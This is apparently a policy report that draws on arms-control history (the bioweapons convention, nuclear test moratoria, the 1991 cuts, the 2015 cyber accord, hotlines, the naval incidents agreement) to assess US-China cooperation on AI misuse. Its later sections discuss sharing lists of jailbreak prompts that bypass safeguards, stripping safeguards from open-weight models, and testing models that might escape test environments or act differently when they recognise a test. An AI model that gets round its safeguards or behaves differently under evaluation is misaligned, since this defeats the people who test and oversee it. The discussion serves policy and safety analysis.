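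The failure also did less harm than it might have. The United States had nuclear weapons and had never relied on Soviet compliance for its safety, so the Soviet programme gave Moscow no decisive advantage. That limits how far the precedent applies. An unverified ban is tolerable if honest members can withstand cheating, but most governments would not expect to withstand a rival that secretly developed much more capable AI. A promise not to use AI in making biological weapons would have the same verification gap as the convention. AI may also widen that gap, because a programme that needs fewer scientists has fewer people who might expose it, as Pasechnik did.

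### The parts that apply to terrorists and criminals

Most of the argument over verification concerns states' own programmes. Inspectors visiting vaccine plants would be unlikely to find a terrorist group in a rented building. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons. Japan had belonged to the convention since 1982, and its police, not foreign inspectors, were in a position to stop the cult.

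Article IV matters most here because it obliges each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory. The convention does not define adequate prevention and leaves the details to each government. Resolution 1540 later made the duty more explicit and extended it to states outside the convention. Article III also forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone, including terrorist groups. Article I does not list specific agents, so national laws based on it can cover an agent designed by an AI tool even if it appears in no catalogue.

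Laws do not stop every insider. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial and some scientists doubt the conclusion. The laboratory was doing permitted work, so an inspection for compliance with the convention would probably have found nothing wrong. Tighter checks on staff and materials might have helped, and a government has good reason to impose those on its own laboratories.

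The information returns help a little, because other governments can see from them which laws a member has passed, and a country that needs a model could copy those laws. Governments file the returns only once a year, which is too slow to warn of an attack. World Health Organization rules, by contrast, require a government to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

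The proposed science mechanism would probably do more about AI than anything else in the Geneva draft. Governments would nominate experts who, acting in their own capacity, would assess new technology and report to all members every year. Like the UN's scientific panel on AI, they could help governments that have no testing institute, and they would not need access to any company's models. By the end of August, delegates had settled how often the experts would report and most of the terms for choosing them. But the mechanism is part of the same report as the passages on trade and verification, so a single government that objects to those passages could block the mechanism too.

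## Unverified restraint in nuclear and cyber affairs

Governments have also made promises that nobody inspects on subjects other than biological weapons. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent, or about 50, have no oversight. They used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden.

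The agreements can be sorted into four classes. In the strictest, an independent body has the right to check what states say. In the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. In the third, states can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them. The fourth and largest class does not provide even for raising concerns. Governments made 17 agreements of the strictest kind in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

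The count comes from a two-day research event in April 2026, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements of the 1970s under independent inspection, although the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to monitor compliance.

The bigger limitation is that the count does not cover whether states kept their promises. Governments may leave out inspections because they can see enough without them, because they promised little, or because they could not agree on any. A study that the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) published in September has the same limitation. It scores the verification in 31 agreements on six features, such as how much access inspectors get and whether visits are automatic, but the scores measure the system's design, not its results. Individual cases are better evidence of whether unverified restraint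 works.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world, so the announcement put pressure on US President Dwight Eisenhower. In August he offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests that autumn and then stopped (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

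The moratorium rested on public statements alone while the three governments tried to negotiate a treaty with inspections. Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But they had not settled who would work at the posts or who could order an inspection, and the negotiators never agreed on these questions. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman found the same kind of fear behind other refusals.

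The moratorium nonetheless lasted for almost three years, though the United States secretly did something close to testing during that time. In 1959 designers at the Los Alamos laboratory realised that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion in some weapons already in service. To assess the risk, they carried out 35 underground experiments with too little nuclear material for a real explosion. The largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of ordinary explosive. According to Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), Eisenhower approved the experiments, and his government decided that they were not weapon tests.

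This was a defensible reading of the promise, but the Soviet government had no chance to dispute it. A similar argument continues today. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) states that the United States has carried out no explosive nuclear tests since 1992. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that the United States has also accused Russia of breaking the "zero yield" standard with experiments that release some nuclear energy. A promise to test AI models before release would invite the same dispute, because a company could say that a trial with a few thousand customers was not a release.

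Armed forces on both sides wanted to resume nuclear testing, and the Soviet Union did so on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. Khrushchev said Western threats of war over Germany had forced him to resume, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, and the two countries set off more than 200 nuclear explosions in 1961 and 1962.

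Better detection would not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet Union did not try to hide its tests. But it had hidden its preparations, and the United States was less ready to resume testing. Within a year of the halt, many of the testing specialists at Los Alamos had moved to other work. A government that pauses in good faith can therefore lose ground to one that secretly prepares to resume.

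### The matching cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but said he would go ahead regardless. Eight days later Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off Soviet ships. Yeltsin repeated and extended these promises for Russia in January 1992. The two sides signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

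Bush acted because he worried about the Soviet arsenal. In August, hardliners had held Gorbachev captive during a failed coup, and American officials feared that nobody was in firm control of the weapons. A treaty would have taken years, but a handful of officials prepared Bush's plan in three weeks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016).

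The cuts also suited both governments. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, point out that the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, that Bush wanted to save money, and that precise conventional weapons had proved effective in the Gulf War. Some senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the Soviet economy was in crisis, and one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

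An earlier Soviet gesture had gone much worse. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and asked Ronald Reagan to join him, but Reagan's advisers dismissed the offer as propaganda. Some of them thought the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and was giving up nothing, while the United States was developing new weapons. Gorbachev had also made the offer public almost as soon as he sent it. Bush, by contrast, had a diplomat brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether this courtesy mattered more than the two leaders' good relationship or the size of the American cuts.

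The American side of the bargain is well documented. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons, including about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles, in 2003. Between 1990 and the end of 1994, the whole American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, though not all of that reduction was due to Bush's announcements.

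Russia's actions are much harder to establish. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 weapons to nearly 21,700, so nobody could calculate how many should remain. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did send the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory back to Russia. A Russian general said in 2007 that his country had halved its air force's tactical weapons and cut those on submarines by 30 per cent, but Russia has released little evidence. By 2017 it had about 1,850 non-strategic warheads, far fewer than any estimate for 1991.

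American assessments of Russia's record have changed over time. In 2020 the United States said that Russia was breaking its promise to eliminate warheads for its ground forces, because it had kept short-range missiles that could carry them. A later American report found Russia in line with its 1991 promises, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Some of the confusion arises because the presidents made the promises in speeches that did not define their terms. The reductions are also reversible. In 2005 Russia said that all its tactical weapons were on its own soil, but it has since announced that it would station some in Belarus, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes.

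The United States and Russia removed thousands of nuclear weapons from service without inspections. The United States could tolerate doubt about Russia's cuts because it wanted to make most of its own anyway.

### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a US-China understanding on AI misuse is an agreement on computer crime. On 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama and Xi agreed in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, for economic advantage. The two governments also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, to hold ministerial talks on the subject twice a year, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

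The accord did not ban spying for national security. It would have permitted an operation like the theft of personnel records on more than 20 million people, which the US government had disclosed that summer and which American officials suspected China of carrying out. American officials said their own agencies spied on foreign governments but did not steal secrets for American companies, so by their account the United States gave up nothing.

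China had more to give up, and Washington had spent more than a year increasing the pressure on it to agree. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing from American companies, the first such charges against foreign officials. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations involved in serious cyber attacks. Shortly before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use these sanctions against Chinese companies.

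The best public evidence on what happened next comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, followed 72 groups of hackers that it believed were working from China or for the Chinese state. It identified 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, of which 182 were on American networks. Lawfare, a website on national security law, read FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from autumn 2015. By May 2016 there were fewer than five, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). (These monthly figures seem to include every break-in still under way, so a long one counts more than once.)

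That is a fall of roughly 90 per cent, but it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. The fall has several explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American charges and threats of sanctions | The fall began just after the charges of May 2014, and was steepest in the months before the accord | Other things changed at the same time |
| Publicity | In 2013 a FireEye subsidiary exposed a Chinese army hacking unit | The fall began more than a year later |
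| Xi's reforms | Xi was centralising the army's hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain | The reforms continued for years, so their timing explains little |
| The accord | Intrusions stayed low after it | Most of the fall came first |
| Better concealment | FireEye saw only part of the world's networks, mostly its customers' | FireEye found no coordinated change in the groups' methods |

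FireEye thought that the reforms, the publicity and the American pressure had contributed to the fall. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that FireEye's chief executive credited the publicity and the charges in particular. The accord may have done more to sustain the fall than to cause it, because it gave Xi a public commitment that he could enforce on his officials and that Washington could hold him to.

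After the accord, 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies, including makers of semiconductors and aircraft, but it was hard to say whether these break-ins violated it. Often FireEye did not see the hackers take anything. When they did collect files, for example on navigation software, either the Chinese armed forces or Chinese companies could have used them. The accord forbade only the second use, so compliance depended on purpose, as it does under the Biological Weapons Convention. Even so, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that in June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

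This did not last. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese hacking of American companies was continuing and seemed to be increasing. The same month Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the accord. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from dozens of technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, and said this breached the 2015 promise. China denied the accusations.

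The accord had probably lost some of its force by then. In 2018 Trump imposed tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods over several complaints, including hacking. China already faced a heavy penalty and could not have avoided most of it by restraining its hackers.

### The UN's rules for cyberspace

In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary rules for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly later called on all its members to follow them. Under the rules, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack each other's computer emergency teams, and they should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

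Under the rule most relevant to AI misuse, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. UN experts explained in 2021 that this does not require a government to monitor everything on its networks. A government that learns of an attack from its territory, perhaps because another state has told it, should take reasonable steps to stop the attack. A government can therefore avoid the duty by claiming not to know about an attack, which makes a formal warning useful.

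States have repeatedly broken the rule on infrastructure. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed on it, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The rule still gave other governments an agreed standard to cite when they condemned the attack.

The rule on territory has had a more mixed record. In May 2021 a criminal group thought to be in Russia shut down the main fuel pipeline to the American East Coast. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the criminals. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of another such group and said it had acted at Washington's request, which showed that Russia could act against these criminals when it wanted to. Russia invaded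 Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

The talks continued despite these disputes. Another group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the UN then ran two rival processes, one backed by the United States and the other by Russia. Both reaffirmed the rules in 2021. The Global Mechanism, a permanent body open to every UN member, took over the work in 2026. It decides by consensus and cannot investigate a breach. States can also warn each other of attacks through a UN directory of official contacts, which opened in 2024. The United States and China could model their incident channel on this directory even before they agree on anything else.

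The rule on territory covers some AI misuse. If criminals use a model running on Chinese servers to attack an American hospital and the US government tells China, China should act. The rule does not apply to China if the criminals download a Chinese open-weight model and run it in Brazil, because the attack does not come from Chinese territory.

### Applying the record to AI misuse

The 1991 cuts mostly held, and the 2015 accord seems to have held for a year or two. In both cases cheating offered limited benefits, outsiders could detect at least some of it, the other side could respond, and important people at home wanted the restraint. These are only two cases, and they could be explained in other ways. But these conditions also help explain why the test moratorium ended and why the UN rules have done little in wartime.

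Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided restraint is easier once a weapon's development has levelled off, as it had in 1991. AI development has not levelled off, so a government that promised to hold back capability would be much more tempted to cheat. Both governments gain less from cheating on safeguards against AI help with pathogens than from cheating on limits on hacking tools, which they use themselves.

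Detection worked best where the evidence appeared outside the suspect's territory. Fallout from atmospheric tests drifts across borders, and hackers leave traces on their victims' computers. A private company could therefore count Chinese break-ins without access to anything in China, and publish the results without exposing American spies. AI-assisted cyber attacks also leave traces, but these may not show which model the attackers used or whether its developer had been careless. If attackers prepared a biological attack in one country, the first evidence elsewhere might be the outbreak itself. Governments would therefore have to look for weak safeguards before anyone exploited them.

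Responding to a breach is harder with AI. In 1961 the United States answered Soviet nuclear tests with its own, but it could not sensibly answer weak Chinese safeguards by removing American ones, because that would expose Americans to more attacks. Washington would need some other penalty, as it did in 2015. Chip restrictions are the obvious choice, but the United States already imposes them to keep its lead. As with the tariffs of 2018, a penalty that China faces anyway gives it no reason to comply. Washington could instead threaten to withdraw something China still has, such as licences to buy Nvidia's H200 or the offending company's access to American customers. Beijing could make similar threats against American companies that sell in China, though few American AI developers offer their models there.

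In a June analysis, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) calls domestic politics "the binding constraint" on agreements and asks whether anyone at home is willing to give something up to keep them. In 1991 the US Navy was glad to be rid of some of its nuclear weapons. In 2015 Xi had his own reasons to rein in army hackers. The nuclear test moratorium had powerful opponents in the US and Soviet armed forces, and it ended when Khrushchev gave in to his. Safeguards against AI help with pathogens have few such opponents. Limits on open weights would meet much more resistance from Chinese AI companies, as would limits on AI hacking tools from US and Chinese intelligence agencies.

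## How rivals have shared safety methods and accident warnings

Rivals have sometimes helped each other prevent accidents. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock for nuclear weapons, and the two governments promised to warn each other of dangerous incidents. Sharing AI safety methods would be a similar kind of help, and governments are similarly hesitant because it might give away an advantage.

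### A lock for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. American scientists developed it after visitors from Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

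Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers who understood the principle could build their own version. The Soviet Union later locked its weapons, although it is hard to know how much the speech contributed to this.

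The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this case with three later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

| Country | What the United States did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Described the lock | Simple device |
| Russia, 1990s | Exchanged technical information on warhead safety | Complex devices; the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun working together |
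| China, 1990s | Let its laboratories meet Chinese ones, but withheld the locks | Complex devices; contacts were new, and ended amid accusations of spying |
| Pakistan, 2000s | Paid for training and equipment to guard weapons, but withheld the locks | Complex devices; Pakistan feared hidden American controls |

Ding argues that these outcomes depended on the complexity of the technology as well as on political will. A government can share a simple device by describing it, but modern locks are part of the warhead's design, so explaining one may reveal how the warhead works. The recipient also needs know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which requires some trust between the two countries' scientists.

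Four cases are too few to separate this explanation from a political one. Russia was barely a rival in the mid-1990s, and American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it awkward for the United States to help Pakistan with its nuclear weapons. But if politics alone explained the sharing, we would expect the United States to have stayed silent in December 1962, when its relations with the Soviet Union were about as bad as they have ever been.

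Some AI safeguards, like the early locks, are easy to explain. A developer can describe in a page how it checks customers' identities, or how a second model screens each answer before the user sees it. Sharing a finished filter for questions about pathogens is riskier, as with modern locks, because its training examples may reveal what government biologists consider most dangerous. A Chinese company would also be unlikely to install an American filter that it could not examine, for much the same reason that Pakistan distrusted American locks.

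### Admitting that something went wrong

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* reproduces the text. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. They would mainly use the hotline, a teletype link between the two capitals, for urgent messages.

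Officials later made the hotline faster. Under a 1976 protocol, a sender could transmit the word "ATOM" and a number, and the recipient would look up the full message. ATOM 333, for example, meant that somebody was interfering with a missile warning system. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a short message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. But the two governments had rarely used the line since the 1967 Arab–Israeli war.

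The United States and the Soviet Union also seem to have stayed silent when the agreement might have applied. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Moscow learned of it from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter. In September 1983 the Soviet system falsely reported five American missiles, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report the alarm as real. The episode became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each government could argue that a false alarm its own staff had recognised created no risk of war, and neither much wanted to tell its rival that its warning system did not work.

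In October 1986, an explosion crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 north of Bermuda with about 30 nuclear warheads on board, and the Soviet government told Washington the same day. After hearing of Gorbachev's message, Reagan (1986) wrote in *Diary Entry*, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Politburo's discussion, which the National Security Archive (2016) published, shows that some members feared the Americans would salvage the wreck and learn its design, but the head of the navy reassured them that the design was out of date. The approaching summit in Reykjavik also gave both leaders a reason to behave well, so the 1971 agreement may have had little to do with the decision to tell Washington.

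After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Moscow said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A member must immediately notify any state that a radioactive release may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and supply details of the accident, including its time, place and nature. Governments name contact points that can receive a notice at any hour. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

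This duty is hard to enforce even when neighbours can detect an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government took responsibility. Similarly, the victim of an intrusion by an AI agent could be certain that it happened but unable to prove whose agent it was.

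### The navies' yearly meeting

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a better record. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, and two serious collisions in 1970 and 1971 persuaded both navies to stop. Naval officers negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, and left out encounters between submarines because the Americans insisted. Crews must avoid collisions and not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each navy should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and review them at annual meetings.

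The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan strained the 1980 yearly US-Soviet review of the Incidents at Sea agreement. In April the Americans alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County. The US Navy considered postponing the review, which was to be held in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the delegation went. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that it was not their navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

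Three years later the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet crews dropped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at these meetings. The Americans also changed how they approached Soviet bombers. This is fairly good evidence that the agreement affected behaviour, although it comes from one side. Pedrozo (2012) goes further and credits the agreement with all but eliminating unsafe behaviour for forty years. That is too generous, since Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. (The Soviet Union claimed those waters as its own, and the agreement covers only waters outside any state's territory.)

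Russian jets flew dangerously close to American ships and aircraft in 2016. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called these incidents "rare hiccups". American officers complained about such behaviour at that year's review, but Stars and Stripes (2016) reported two more close encounters between warships within about a month. The navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

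The navies had an easier task than AI officials would have. Both crews see a near-collision, so neither side reveals much by discussing it. The officers at the meeting can also order their crews to act differently. An American AI official may first hear of an incident from a company, and may have no power to make it change anything.

### If nobody picks up the phone

Sceptics of the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 can point to China's record in crises. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan, American officials spent hours trying to reach a senior official in Beijing. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Chinese officials may need approval from top leaders before they can say anything, and some have worried that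 crisis lines encourage the Americans to take risks near China.

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange the notices that their arms agreements require. A 1988 agreement required advance notice of all launches of the two countries' long-range missiles, where earlier agreements had covered only some (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*). Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still lists launch notices among the most important ways to reduce nuclear risk. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the American office is staffed at all hours and tests the line with its Russian counterpart every two hours. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone, and the line stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in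 2022.

Routine messages had kept the centre's line ready for an unusual one on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised its military alert level, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not aimed at Russia, a message that did not need a reply to be useful.

In 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers watching for missiles. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether Russia was under attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centre would have delivered the warning, but they concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a war.

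For AI, Washington and Beijing could agree on duty officers, test the line often and use it for ordinary alerts about software flaws. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. According to China Daily, Chan thinks an official dialogue matters because it shows Chinese participants that their leaders approve. A notice should also contain something the recipient can check, because a bare assurance that an intrusion was an accident would be much easier to fake. If an American company loses control of an AI agent, Washington could send the network addresses the agent is using, and Chinese engineers could look for them in their own records.

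### Nuclear operators who review each other

After Chernobyl, the companies that run nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) so that they could learn from one another's mistakes. It was set up in Moscow in 1989, with American and Soviet members. Teams of staff from other stations, often from several countries, spend a few weeks at a plant, watch people work and give the managers a confidential report. WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant. Its members cooperate partly because an accident anywhere can put them out of business. Germany shut eight of its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011.

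Fukushima also exposed a weakness in WANO's reviews. The plant's owner was a member, but the visiting teams had concentrated on how staff operated plants and paid much less attention to whether a plant's design could withstand a large tsunami. WANO later expanded its reviews to include some aspects of design and preparation for severe accidents.

Governments have a separate system under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants on land. The United States, China and Russia are all members. About every three years, each member reports on how it meets its duties under the convention. Other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The debates are confidential, and the convention has no inspectors or penalties.

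This procedure demands more of a government than the yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, which few people read closely. An official who has to answer a foreign regulator's questions in person has a reason to get the report right. But members could still refuse expensive duties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

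The 1994 convention would be easier to copy for AI than WANO's visits. Power companies in different countries rarely compete for customers, while OpenAI and DeepSeek do, and a visitor who watched either company's engineers at work would learn trade secrets. Under a similar agreement, the American and Chinese governments could each write a report on how their developers prevent misuse and answer the other's questions, without opening any laboratories to visitors.

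### What an exchange might give away

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of sharing AI safety research with a rival. First, the research might advance AI capabilities everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for instance, made them safer but also more useful. Second, an exchange might help the rival catch up. Third, it might expose secrets about something other than AI. An American study of how AI could attack US digital infrastructure, for example, would require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which Washington would not want China to have. Fourth, it might give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a flaw in shared software.

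They rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Tests of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
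| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification research are the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident and rules for reporting one, which the new US-China channel lacks. Their conclusion about verification covers joint research, so it is not evidence that governments would accept inspections.

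These ratings are judgements and cover only the risks. Protocols are rated low-risk largely because they contain what everyone already knows, which also limits how much anyone can learn from them. A government that always chose the area with the lowest risk might exchange documents for years without improving any safeguards. Tests are riskier to share, but the recipient is more likely to learn something from them.

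The risk also varies considerably within each area. Suppose an American institute sends a Chinese one a method for testing whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, similar to the 2025 trial in Massachusetts. The method covers how to recruit people, assign them to groups, choose a harmless stand-in for dangerous work and judge the results. Sharing it would do almost nothing to advance AI, though it might help the recipient a little if it included techniques for getting the best answers from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, was once enough to improve its performance on many tasks. A developer could also train a model to score higher on the test.

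The main danger is that the choice of tasks might reveal which steps American biodefence experts consider hardest for an attacker. The institute could avoid this by using a stand-in that is already public and leaving out its private questions. The Chinese institute would still learn, for example, how many participants it needs, since the Massachusetts trial had too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

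A list of prompts that defeat safeguards is much more dangerous to share. It would not advance AI, but anyone who received or stole it could use it immediately, and a prompt that works on one company's model often works on others. Bucknall and colleagues rate the chance of harm from sharing tests as minimal to moderate, which seems too low for such a list. Software researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker and wait for a fix before publishing. This would help with AI too, although a developer that blocks one prompt may leave close variants working. It would do little for open-weight models, because attackers can remove their safeguards without any list.

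A safer exchange would give each country only the prompts that bypass the safeguards on its own companies' models. If American testers found a prompt that made a Chinese company's online service help with a pathogen, they could check that it did not work on American models and then report it to the company. Some intelligence officers would probably prefer to keep the prompt for themselves, as they do with software flaws.

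MacCarthy and Schonander cite American and Soviet cooperation on verification technology as a precedent for exchanging ways to red-team models. Their proposal could cover sharing the tactics that succeed as well as the red-teaming methods, unless the two governments also followed Knight and Singer's rule and kept those tactics to themselves.

### Safer and more usable

Making a rival's AI safer may also make it more useful to the rival. The locks on American nuclear weapons made it easier to justify keeping thousands of bombs near the front line in Europe. Similarly, a good filter might let a Chinese company release a powerful model that it would otherwise keep private.

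Sharing a weak safeguard can increase misuse if it persuades a cautious developer to release a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model without a filter, but it will certainly release the model if a rival shares one. If the filter prevents 80 per cent of misuse, sharing it reduces expected misuse from 50 to 20 per cent of what an unprotected release would cause. If the filter prevents only 30 per cent, expected misuse rises to 70 per cent.

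Many Chinese developers release their models whether or not they get help, so sharing safety methods with them is unlikely to make matters worse. It may also achieve little when they publish the weights. Sharing does the most good when a company runs its model on its own servers and would have offered it to the public anyway.

Sharing safety methods might help a rival's companies win customers, and it might benefit the rival's armed forces. A filter for questions about pathogens is of little use to an army. Research on keeping AI agents under control is more sensitive, because an army also wants agents that follow orders. Sheehan has suggested that the United States and China discuss how to build test environments that powerful models cannot escape, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both would help prevent accidents, but American officials could reasonably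 worry that they would also make Chinese military AI more dependable.

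## Testing misuse safeguards without access to model internals

A government can test whether a rival's chatbot would help with an attack by asking it. This requires no inspectors and, if the model is on public sale, no permission. A Shanghai laboratory tested 18 models in 2025, including American ones, and American and British institutes have since tested several Chinese models. But the American and Chinese governments have not agreed on a testing method, so each can dismiss the other's results as propaganda or poor technique.

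### Ability and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do with as little interference from its safeguards as possible, while a safeguard test measures how often the public version gives dangerous help. The results can differ widely because a strong model may refuse almost every dangerous request. That model still becomes dangerous if somebody gets past the refusals, whereas a weak model may do little harm even if it answers everything.

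CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested capabilities and safeguards separately in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In the capability tests, it ran American models with their outer safeguards switched off, including the filters that screen requests and answers. In the safeguard tests, it ran them as ordinary customers get them.

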